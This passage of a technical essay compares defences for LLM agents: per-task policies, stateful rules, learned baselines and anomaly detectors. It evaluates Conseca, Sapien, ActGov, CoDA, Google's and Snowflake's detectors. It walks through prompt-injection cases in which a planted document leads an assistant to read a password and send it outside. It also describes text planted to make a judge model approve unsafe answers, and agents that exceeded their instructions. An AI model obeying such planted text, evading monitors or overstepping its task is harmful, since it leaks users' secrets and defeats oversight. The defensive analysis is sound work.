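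Task alignment doesn't distinguish the runs soon enough because it covers only the steps before the call. In run B, the assistant has so far only opened the document it was supposed to summarise.

Checking action alignment distinguishes run A from run B before the password is read, because a sales report needs the sales database and a summary of a supplier's document doesn't. The control can make this check only if it has the employee's request.

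Run C is harder to judge. The sales password might open the archive, so reading it could help with the task and pass H_a, which the March paper describes as a test of whether an action contributes to the objective. The microphone example suggests the opposite verdict, because that action might also have helped. The July paper says more clearly that an action can pursue the right goal and still exceed what the goal authorises, as when an agent deletes a production database to free up storage. By that standard run C fails, since a request for an archive figure doesn't authorise using another system's password.

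The call itself is little help in judging data isolation, because it sends the name of a secret to the secret store, which the assistant's role is allowed to do in every run. Only the next call sends the password elsewhere. A control that missed the danger in run B could still block that outgoing message, but the password would already be in the agent's context.

None of the three runs exposes the fault in the printed formula, because run B already fails on action alignment, but a small change to run A does. Suppose the uploaded plan tells the assistant to fetch the sales figures with the finance administrator's password. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) studies such injections, which can keep the behaviour appropriate to the task while adding a violation. It holds that outside content may guide a task but cannot authorise departures from the user's request and the system's instructions. Using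 the administrator's password would produce the right report, so the printed formula would allow the call, by the reasoning that Siu and colleagues apply to the payment card. The repaired clause would reject it, provided that the control correctly inferred that the instruction to use the password came from the plan and not the employee.

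## Can rules be written from the task before the agent acts?

A control doesn't need to trace an instruction to its source if it sets the limits of a task before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. In run A, the employee's request arrives before the assistant opens the uploaded plan, so rules drawn from the request alone can't include anything hidden in the plan. A contextual policy is a set of rules on tool calls for a single task. Unlike a learned baseline, it requires no record of past behaviour. Ordinary code can enforce it, whereas a classifier that compares each call with the user's words has to make a new judgment for each one.

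### Why one list for all tasks fails

An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted actions. It works well for a program with a single purpose, because the developer knows in advance what the program will do. For the document assistant, an allowlist might look like this:

```
allow  open_document(any uploaded file)
allow  read_secret("sales-db" or "archive-db")
allow  query_database(any database)
allow  send_email(any recipient)
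```

Employees sometimes want a report sent to a customer or an auditor, so the list allows any recipient. It therefore permits every call in both runs, including run B's email to the outside address. The firm could stop run B by removing `read_secret`, but then the assistant couldn't write sales reports either. Fixed rules on single calls can't separate the two runs, because each call in run B is also part of some legitimate task.

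In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested fixed policies on an agent that had file and email tools on a Linux machine. They gave it 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and planted a message with an instruction to forward all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks over five trials. With a strict policy that blocked every change to files or mail, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a loose policy that blocked only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2 tasks, but the policy did not stop it from forwarding the emails.

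### A policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian propose Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The developer first decides which information an attacker can't influence, called the trusted context. In the prototype, this was the user's name, the date and time, the email addresses and categories in the mailbox, and the names of files and folders.

The policy-writing model receives each request along with the trusted context, the tools' documentation and some example policies. It doesn't see the contents of any email or file. For each tool, it writes a rule specifying whether the agent may use the tool in this task, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. Ordinary code then checks each proposed call against these rules and allows it if it matches. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try something else.

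For example, for a request to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed `send_email` only from Alice's account, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line. It ruled out `delete_email` because the task didn't involve deleting anything.

With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as under the loose fixed policy. It could forward the emails only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent messages. This is encouraging, but one planted message is too few to estimate an attack success rate. Tsai and Bagdasarian say that writing a policy can take seconds, but they don't report a measured delay.

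The trusted context determines how narrow a policy can be. If the developer trusts the addresses in the company's directory, the model can restrict emails to one team. Without those addresses, it might have to allow emails to everyone at the company. But anything in the trusted context can also carry an attack, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could contain instructions. For the document assistant, the trusted context should include the names of the secrets, because the policy has to specify which one the assistant may read. The name of an uploaded file would be a poor choice because the supplier may have picked it.

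### Rules that remember earlier calls

Conseca checks each call without regard to the ones before it, so it can't limit the order or number of calls. One email may be harmless while hundreds of them flood an inbox. A stateful rule takes earlier calls into account. The firm could add one to the document assistant's fixed list:

```
once read_secret has run in this task:
    deny send_email unless the recipient works for the firm
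```

Run A still succeeds because the report goes to the employee who asked for it. In run B, the rule blocks the email to the outside address. The rule distinguishes the two runs only at that point, after the assistant has read the password. It would also stop the assistant from sending a sales report to an outside auditor, and it doesn't affect run C, where the password stays inside the firm.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of memory with a policy for each request. Two of the four researchers also designed Conseca. As in Conseca, a model writes the policy before the agent starts, but here the model sees only the request and the tools' documentation. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls. It can store the result of one call under a name and compare the arguments of later calls with it.

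In Sapien's notation, a dot means "followed by", a plus sign means "one or more times", and `@pw` stores a result as `pw`. Policies for the three requests could look like this:

```
Run A (a sales report):
  open_document(file="plan.docx")
  . read_secret(secret_id="sales-db")@pw
  . query_database(database="sales", password=PREDICATE(is_pw))+
  . send_email(to="employee@firm.example")

Run B (a summary of a document):
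  open_document(file="supplier.pdf")

Run C (a figure from the archive):
  read_secret(secret_id="archive-db")@pw
  . query_database(database="archive", password=PREDICATE(is_pw))+
```

`is_pw` is a short function that checks whether the password in the query is the one the assistant has just read. The summary in run B appears in the chat, so it needs no other tool. When the planted instruction leads the assistant to call `read_secret`, the code blocks the call because the policy doesn't include it. In run C, the assistant may read the archive's password but not the sales password.

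| Rules in force | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on single calls | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, plus no outside email after reading a secret | Allowed | Password read, email blocked | Allowed |
| Policy for the request | Allowed | Reading the password blocked | Reading the sales password blocked |

For these three requests, a Conseca policy could also produce the last row, since it can restrict which secret the assistant reads. It would be too permissive when the right argument becomes known only during the task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The recipient and amount are unknown until the agent reads the transaction history, so a rule on single calls must allow any payment. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender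 and an amount that appear in the list.

An agent may work on two parts of a task in turn, which complicates enforcement. For example, an agent that has to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to Bob might start by searching the inbox, and that search could belong to either part. Sapien keeps track of every position in the policy that the calls so far could have led to, along with the stored results for each, and drops the positions that later calls rule out. It refuses a call only if none of the remaining positions allows it.

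Ordinary code can't check some requirements, such as that an email accurately summarises a document. For these, a policy can send a yes-or-no question to a second language model, which receives only the texts it has to compare. An attacker might cause this model to give the wrong answer, but the other rules would still apply, so the email could go only to the permitted recipient.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four recent models on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks are mostly short, and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer tasks than agents with no policy. On Toolathlon, which only Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted in full, the completion rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy.

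To test security, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool any second model that read the attacker's text. They then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, rather than planting instructions and counting how often agents followed them. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simpler policy that listed only the permitted tools for each task ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, the researchers designed attacks that used the same tools as the task itself. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of these attacks, and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%.

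More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of some text. In one Toolathlon attack, the agent has to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a strong recommendation to hire. A rule on the file's name can't detect this. Similarly, a planted instruction in run A could make the assistant put false figures or even the password in the report, and the policy above would still allow the email to the employee.

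Sapien's main drawback is the time it adds. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with it and 12 to 62 seconds without, mostly because the model took 43 to 100 seconds to write the policy. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds, or about 24%. Checking a call against the coded rules took less than a millisecond.

### Fixed rules and a model that fills in a form

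In Conseca and Sapien, new rules normally take effect without anyone reviewing them. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the rules in advance and use the model at run time only to extract facts.

Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. A program called a solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated security requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final set, which then stays fixed.

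During a task, ActGov turns each proposed call into a kind of form, with a limited set of possible answers for each field. Code fills in the fields it can answer from the system's records, such as whether the call sends data out or whether the run already includes a sensitive read. A language model fills in the fields that require interpreting text, such as whether a recipient's address came from the user, a trusted file or untrusted content. Fixed conditions on the completed form then determine whether the call may run.

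Some of these conditions depend on the user's request, which determines the tools and resources available for the task. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data out unless the trusted request calls for it. A third group requires approval or escalation in doubtful cases, such as when the model made up an argument. In run B, the condition based on the request should already block `read_secret`. If it didn't, the form for the outgoing email would show a sensitive read earlier in the run and a recipient taken from untrusted content.

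The solver's guarantee covers the rules but not the answers on the form. To determine where an address came from, the model may have to read text that an attacker wrote. If the attacker convinces the model that the address came from the user, the answer on the form will be wrong. Limiting the choice of answers leaves less room for error, but tracing a call to its source is still difficult.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks also involve following instructions from third parties. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 6.9% of cases without ActGov and in none with it. The models completed 65.3% to 87.8% of tasks without ActGov and 61.2% to 75.5% with it. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of cases without ActGov and in at most 0.7% with it. Task completion on AgentDyn was unchanged for one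 model but fell from 76.7% to 60.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The paper does not report how much delay ActGov adds. Checking the fixed conditions should take very little time, but the model that fills in the form would add some delay.

ActGov's rules worked poorly on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers applied the rules developed for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the tasks. With the AgentDyn rules, it completed 22.4% of the AgentDojo tasks. A firm would therefore have to revise the rules whenever it gave the assistant a new kind of work. Even the 60.0% completion rate on AgentDyn may be too high, because some of the test tasks had probably also helped to shape the rules. The researchers divided pairs of tasks and attacks between development and testing, and the completion rates match counts out of all 60 tasks.

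### Restrictions while the model writes

Conseca, Sapien and ActGov accept or refuse a call after the agent proposes it. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the policy while the model is still composing the call. Its system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which start from random or masked text and refine the whole passage over many steps, whereas most language models write from left to right.

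At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, the short pieces of text it works with, at every position. CoDA takes the most likely version of the whole passage and looks for parts that the policy restricts, such as the name of a tool or a recipient. In those parts it sets the probability of forbidden values to zero and rescales the rest:

```
new probability of v = old probability of v / total for all allowed values
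```

Suppose a model choosing a recipient gives Eve a probability of 70%, Alice 20% and Bob 10%, but the policy allows only Alice and Bob. CoDA removes Eve and rescales the other two, so Alice's probability becomes 20/30, or about 67%, and Bob's about 33%. This is the closest permitted distribution to the model's own by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Names often consist of several tokens, so CoDA checks complete values. Otherwise it might accept "Al" from Alice followed by "ob" from Bob. The model then continues from the corrected version and can adapt the surrounding text.

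Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo against an attacker who had up to 100 attempts at each attack and could improve the planted text after every failure. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded against the DiffusionGemma model on 28.6% of office tasks and 95.2% of Slack messaging tasks, with travel and banking in between. When CoDA used policies that people had checked and revised, no attack succeeded in any of the four areas. Task completion fell from 54.2% to 44.4% in banking and rose in the other areas. The largest rise was in travel, from 25.2% to 68.8%, probably because the attacks had been diverting the undefended agent from its task. CoDA added between 0.1 and 12.3 seconds per task.

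Policies that a language model wrote without human review were weaker. In three areas they also stopped every attack, but in banking 9.0% to 12.5% of attacks succeeded. Writing a policy took 5 to 9 seconds on average, depending on the model.

CoDA's advantage over a check at the end is that the agent completes more tasks. When the researchers applied the human-checked policies only at the last refinement step, attackers succeeded in 1.6% of Slack cases and in none elsewhere, but the agent completed 35.5% of Slack tasks instead of 66.7%, and no banking tasks. A correction at the last step leaves the model no chance to adjust the rest of the call. The test doesn't show that CoDA is better than Conseca or Sapien, which explain a refusal to the agent and let it try again. CoDA is also of little use to a firm whose assistant runs on a conventional model.

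### Comparing the four systems

| System and test | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca, 20 Linux tasks | Not measured | 70% → 60% | "Seconds", not measured |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | 100% → 4.8–6.8%, with the agent already hijacked | 1–5 fewer of 97 tasks | Average task 12–62 s → 66–144 s |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | 100% → 35.4%, with the agent already hijacked | Within 4% | Average task 548 s → 679 s |
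| ActGov, AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65.3–87.8% → 61.2–75.5% | Not measured |
| ActGov, AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7% → 43.3–66.7% | Not measured |
| CoDA, AgentDojo, human-checked policies | 28.6–95.2% → 0% | 25.2–62.9% → 44.4–68.8% | 0.1–12.3 s |
| CoDA, AgentDojo, model-written policies | 28.6–95.2% → 0–12.5% | 25.2–62.9% → 45.8–65.7% | 0.8–11.0 s, plus 5–9 s to write the policy |

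The ranges are across different models, except for CoDA, where they are across the four areas of AgentDojo with DiffusionGemma. The CoDA completion rates come from runs under attack, and the others come from runs without an attack.

The systems can't be ranked by their attack figures, because the figures measure different things. Sapien's 4.8% to 6.8% is the share of attacks that a fully hijacked agent could carry out, while ActGov's zero is the share that succeeded against models that often ignored the planted text anyway. The CoDA experiments show how much the type of attack matters. With AgentDojo's fixed attack texts, 5.3% of attacks on the undefended DiffusionGemma succeeded in Slack and none did in travel. Once the attacker could adapt, these rates rose to 95.2% and 74.1%. Zhang and colleagues report no such adaptive attacks on ActGov, so its near-zero rates are weaker evidence than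 they appear.

Conseca uses a language model to write policies, but that model never sees untrusted content unless the developer has wrongly marked it as trusted, and ordinary code enforces the policies. Cardei and colleagues misread this when they suggest that Conseca remains exposed to planted instructions because it uses a language model to write and enforce policies at run time.

### When the request leaves the details open

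A common objection to contextual policies is that people's requests are too vague to turn into rules. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a request such as "handle my inbox" leads to a broad policy. If a user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two people named Bob, Sapien allows a reply to either, even though one may be an attacker. They suggest that the system could detect vague requests and ask the user to clarify before it writes the policy, but Sapien doesn't do this yet. For the document assistant, a request to prepare everything for the quarterly review might justify reading several passwords. Asking which databases to include would narrow the policy without burdening the user much, as long as such questions were rare.

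Other requests are precise but depend on something the agent hasn't read yet. If the employee asks the assistant to send the report to the contact named in the plan, Conseca has to allow either too many recipients or too few. A Sapien policy can allow only addresses that appear in the plan, but anyone who can edit the plan can add one.

A request to complete the items on a to-do list delegates even more. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy for it. Once the agent has fetched the list, the policy-writing model reads it and fills the gap with rules for its items. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's intent because the user has in effect made the list part of the request. That holds only if an attacker can't edit the list, so their security test treated any gap filled from a source an attacker controlled as allowing every call.

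For travel and office tasks, CoDA withholds a sensitive action until an approved source has supplied the value missing from the request. For banking tasks, it leaves an argument unrestricted if the request doesn't provide a value, which may be why the model-written policies failed under adaptive attack only in banking. The human-checked policies fixed this, but the agent completed fewer banking tasks with them than with the model-written ones.

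### When the policy is wrong

The policy-writing model can also make mistakes, and a policy that is too strict stops legitimate work. One Sapien policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Others left out a tool that the agent needed to look something up. Conseca refused steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent then failed to make progress.

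An agent can sometimes recover if it learns why the code refused a call. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the step that would have completed the task, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to finish.

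Policies that are too loose are harder to notice because nothing stops working. One Sapien policy limited which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who the new recipient could be. Another misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. As printed, Conseca's example policy for urgent emails only checks that the recipient's address contains "@work.com", so it would also accept an address at work.com.example.net.

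Automatic checks can find some of these errors. Comparing a policy with the tools' specifications would have caught the misnamed parameter, as Tiffany and colleagues point out, and ActGov's solver can find contradictions between rules. Neither check can establish whether a valid rule matches what the user meant. People can judge that, and Conseca gives a reason for each rule partly so that users or experts can review it. But if employees had to approve a policy for every request, many would soon do so without reading it. Reviewing one fixed set of rules, as in ActGov, takes far less effort over time, though the rules fit only the tasks they were designed for.

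### When the user asks for harm

A contextual policy authorizes the agent's actions based on the user's request, so it offers no protection against harmful or mistaken requests. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if a user asks for a scam email or names the wrong file to delete, Sapien will write a policy that allows it. They leave harmful requests to the model's safety training and to content moderation, and suggest a separate confirmation step for actions that are hard to undo.

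Neither safety training nor moderation is likely to help with a confused deputy. If an employee who isn't entitled to see the sales figures asks for run A's report, the request looks harmless and the policy allows every step.

Rules that hold for every task can limit the damage. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with hand-written ones, and ActGov includes such rules from the start. The firm could forbid the assistant to show anyone a password. It couldn't write a similar rule for the sales figures, because some employees are entitled to see them and the request doesn't show which ones.

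## Can a control recognise a deviation from past behaviour or from the whole run?

Whoever writes rules for the document assistant has to foresee what it may legitimately do. A firm can instead have software learn the assistant's normal behaviour and flag departures from it, or have a second language model read each run and judge whether the steps make sense together. Either method can catch misuse that no rule covers. But hostile runs are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

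### Building a baseline

A baseline is a record of an application's past behaviour against which software compares new behaviour. For the document assistant, a month of logs might boil down to this:

```
tools       open_document, read_secret, query_database, send_email
order       open_document → read_secret → query_database → send_email
volume      at most one secret per run
recipients  employees, now and then the auditors
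```

Run A fits this record. Run B departs from it only when the assistant emails the outside address, because reading a secret after opening a document is normal for this assistant. Run C departs from it sooner, since no earlier run contains a failed login followed by a call for another system's password. The baseline could therefore flag run C at the password call, without access to the employee's request. It would also flag the first report an employee legitimately sends to a customer.

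Commercial products track similar signals. The security vendor Exabeam lists an agent's first use of a tool, a sudden rise in blocked prompts, risky use after hours from a new location, and a model version that differs from the approved one.

The order of calls is harder to learn than a list of tools. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, all of which a gateway in front of the tools can log. Its example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then calls a tool for each relevant department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call the tools for these departments in either order.

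To allow for this, the software sorts the tools into levels. The keyword lookup is at the top, the analysis is below it, and the departments share the lowest level. Tools on the same level can swap places. The software then cuts past runs into short units that pass down through the levels, such as lookup, analysis and orthopaedics, and derives conditions for each unit. It checks a new run against the structure first and then against the conditions. If the agent calls orthopaedics before the keyword lookup, the run fails the structural check. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the structural check but fails the conditions because the department doesn't match the symptom.

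Liu and colleagues tested this on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The software reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of abnormal runs that are flagged. Almost a fifth of the runs were abnormal, and precision drops steeply when abnormal runs are rarer.

### Why agents strain a baseline

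An agent chooses its path on each run, and people keep finding new uses for it, whereas a conventional program follows the same few paths every day. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives an idea of how much this difference matters. Zavrak trained classifiers on normal and attacked runs from a benchmark of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. He measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

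One classifier received only the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. It scored 0.898 when the test runs came from tasks it had seen in training, and 0.640 when the tasks were new. Zavrak concluded that it had learned which tools go with which task rather than what an attack looks like. A firm whose employees keep giving the assistant new kinds of work should expect a score closer to 0.640.

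The agent itself also changes. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, watches its internal agents. They note that each version of a model can respond differently to the same prompt or tool description. More than 70% of organisations now use three or more models, and teams tend to keep old models running after they adopt new ones. The average amount of text per request also more than doubled in a year for Datadog's median customer, so a limit based on last year's requests would flag many of this year's ordinary ones.

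A firm can rebuild the baseline after every change, but it then has few runs to learn from. If it keeps the old record, the baseline gets looser over time. In Liu and colleagues' method, new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove earlier ones. A workflow that the firm has abandoned would still count as normal, and so would anything an intruder did while the software was learning.

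Levine and colleagues treat a deviation as a lead for an investigator, not as evidence of an attack. They also advise against security alerts based on a rise in cost or text volume alone. One of their detections requires both a prompt that looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool result that contains sensitive data in the same session. They limit the sensitive data to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because ordinary email addresses often appear in routine work. The combination still indicates only a possible leak, since neither event shows that the data left the company.

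### Detectors that learn from content

Zavrak's classifiers did much better when given the text of the arguments and results as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. On unfamiliar tasks, the same type of classifier's score rose from 0.640 to 0.891. A simpler method that combines many decision trees scored 0.975. That method caught 92.7% of attacked runs and flagged 7.1% of normal ones.

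These results look better than a firm could expect. All the attacked runs came from a single language model, while the normal runs came from eight, so the classifier may have partly learned that model's style. On a second benchmark, with shorter runs and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784, and the four conventional methods flagged 21% to 31% of normal runs. Zavrak also cites another group's detector that flagged 66.7% of benign data.

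Detection also varied by type of attack. In one test, the classifier caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both a tool's arguments and its results, but only 36.8% of those that altered the arguments alone. Zavrak's explanation is that replacing one file path or identifier with another barely changes the embedding. For the document assistant, the right secret and the wrong one differ by a single word.

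All of these classifiers learned from labelled attacks, and most firms have few or none of their own. Zavrak tried training first on normal runs alone, which is close to how a baseline works, and then adding labels. The initial training on normal runs gave no reliable advantage. With labels for 1% of the runs, AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.547 with it and 0.584 without it, both barely above chance.

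*TrajAD* (2026) also identifies the shortage of labelled anomalies as an obstacle, and creates its own by altering correct runs at some point and letting them continue from there. General-purpose language models had difficulty telling the altered runs from the normal ones, but a model trained for the task did better. The trained model checks a run periodically and can stop the agent before the next step, whereas Zavrak's classifiers need the finished run.

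### A statistical pass, then a language model

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, covers agents on Google's own agent platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions from all the traffic. A language model then reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. For cases that need a closer look, another layer examines the individual calls and the history of their parameters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google runs the service alongside an older one that looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to malicious addresses.

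Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a company's inventory agent with a tool that lists products. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time with a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The run may contain no error and break no explicit rule. The statistical pass flags it for the number and repetition of its calls. The language model then identifies the exchange as systematic scraping of the catalogue. The system reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

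A control that checks one call at a time would have missed this, because each call is an ordinary request for the next hundred items. But the verdict could still be wrong, because someone preparing a stocktake might need the full catalogue, and the example leaves out the permissions that determine whether this user may have it. The 95% is also hard to interpret, because neither Google Cloud's overview nor the Help Net Security article reports whether about 95 of every 100 such findings proved correct, or gives any detection or false positive rate.

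The statistical pass saves money because the language model reads only part of the traffic, but a session with ordinary statistics never reaches the model. Run B consists of one document, one secret and one email, so neither its volume nor its repetition would stand out. The outside address might, if the first pass checks recipients.

Google's analysis also happens outside the live run, so the agent doesn't wait for it. An application can fetch the findings and block later calls if severity and probability exceed thresholds its developers set. This could stop the scraping partway through in the catalogue example. But in run B, the assistant needs only two calls to read the password and send it away, so it may well finish before the finding arrives.

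To use the service, a firm has to log its agents' prompts and responses, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave this logging off by default. Google is also working on letting firms define their own anomalies in plain language and fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. The test would let a firm count the false alarms before acting on any of them.

A language model that reads whole runs also has weaknesses. Levine and colleagues describe a model that scores other agents' conversations and comes across text telling it to ignore its criteria and approve an unsafe answer. An attacker could plant a document containing instructions for both the agent and the model reading its run. The record may also be incomplete. Datadog's researchers found a malicious add-on for Claude Code that sent the user's access token to an attacker while Claude Code was still preparing the prompt. The model later refused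 to run the add-on, so a reader with only the model's inputs and outputs would have seen the refusal but not the theft.

### Snowflake's two accounts

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has tested a detector on its own employees' agents and plans to offer it to customers. It published two accounts of the results in October 2026.

The earlier account describes software that puts a session's messages, calls and results in order, triages them, and passes suspicious items to a separate adjudication stage. Snowflake then reviewed 610 flagged sessions, looking at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

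| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The confirmed and open cases together made up only 8% of the flags. Most of the rest was legitimate work that resembled an attack, much as Sophos found on Windows machines. Examples included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context, which is a reason to be careful with a figure like Google's 95%. The confirmed cases included misuse by employees and agents that exceeded their instructions. In some, another control had already blocked the attempt.

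Snowflake doesn't present these numbers as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector had selected the sessions, and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The account doesn't give the total number of sessions, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from it. It also doesn't mention a review of sessions that the detector didn't flag, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

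The later account covers two trials. In one, Snowflake ran the detector over three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by employees who test the company's security by attacking it. A light model screened the sessions, and a stronger one examined those it flagged, using additional context such as the employee's role and the scope of the authorised test. The light model found potentially risky activity by every tester. After the stronger model considered the authorised scope, the detector raised no alerts.

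The other trial covered about 12,000 runs by engineering staff and flagged three users. One flag was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for everybody who shared a cloud workspace. The other two users were doing development work that resembled a search for machines on a network.

The testers' result is good evidence that context can remove false alarms, because security testers do what intruders do and only their authorisation distinguishes them. But a detector that ignored everything the testers did would also have raised no alerts. Snowflake doesn't report whether any tester went beyond the agreed scope, or whether anyone planted such a case to test the detector. Such a case would be hard to detect, and it matters because testers have the skills and access to do damage. The 6,000 sessions may not have contained any misuse, in which case they couldn't measure how well the detector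 finds it.

Snowflake had three other models independently check every run, including those the detector had classified as harmless, and people reviewed the runs on which the models disagreed. This could have uncovered cases the detector missed, but the account doesn't include the number of disagreements or the reviewers' findings. If all three models made the same mistake about a run, no person would have reviewed it.

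The engineers' trial doesn't give a false positive rate either. Snowflake counts the runs but reports the flags per user, and it doesn't say how many engineers took part or how many of their runs the detector flagged.

The later account probably replaced the earlier one. Copies from 13 and 14 October have nearly the same title and web addresses with the same ending, and a 3 November copy of Snowflake's product page, like the later account, describes the detector as a two-stage engine. Neither account mentions the other, though, and the later one gives no reason to doubt the 610 reviews. The detector's purpose had also grown. The earlier account says it focuses on cyber misuse by users and isn't a general detector of misaligned agents, while the later one includes agents that overreach, biological threats and breaches of company policy. The two sets of figures count different things for different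 groups of people, so they don't show that false flags fell from 92% to almost none.

### How many flags are real

Snowflake now applies the detector to about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate may be lower. It can't be much higher than 0.2%, since nearly all the runs are presumably legitimate.

That sounds very low, but its effect depends on how rare bad runs are. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is bad, that the detector catches 90% of bad runs, and that it flags 0.2% of legitimate ones. Of a million runs, 100 are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags about 2,000 of the 999,900 legitimate runs. So 90 of roughly 2,090 flags are real, or about 4%. In general, with `b` for the share of bad runs, `d` for the detection rate and `f` for the false positive rate:

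```
share of flags that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))
                             = 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.002 × 0.9999)
                             ≈ 0.043
```

At 18,000 runs a day, this comes to about 38 flags, of which one or two are for bad runs, and roughly one missed bad run every five or six days. A small team can read 38 flags a day, but if the detector blocked those runs automatically, it would stop about 36 legitimate ones a day.

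The 1 in 10,000 and the 90% are assumptions, because Snowflake has published neither figure. The table varies the inputs.

| Share of bad runs | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real flags per million runs | False flags per million runs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 90 | 200 | 31% |
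| 1 in 10,000 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 93 | 71,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 90% | 0.2% | 1,800 | 2,000 | 47% |

Catching every bad run would hardly change the share of flags that are real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to almost a third. The 92.7% and 7.1% come from Zavrak's best classifier on unfamiliar tasks. In Snowflake's traffic, a 7.1% false positive rate would mean nearly 1,300 false alarms a day.

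Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of such a detector when bad runs are rare. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Snowflake's earlier account cites 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models, but the figure appears in a list of plans, with no description of the test.

Reading runs in two stages can achieve a low false positive rate. If a quick first pass flags 2% of legitimate runs and a careful second reading clears nine out of ten of those, 0.2% remain flagged. However, missed cases add up across the stages. If each stage catches 95% of the bad runs that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

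A firm can also look where bad runs are more common. Levine and colleagues gave priority to chat agents that deal with customers, because these accept outside input and can act on a user's behalf. For the document assistant, the firm might examine only runs in which it opens a file from outside the company and then reads a secret. If 1 in 500 of those runs were bad, nearly half the flags would be correct. The firm would miss an employee who asks the assistant for figures he isn't entitled to see, because he doesn't need an outside file to do that.

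## What do identity and permissions add?

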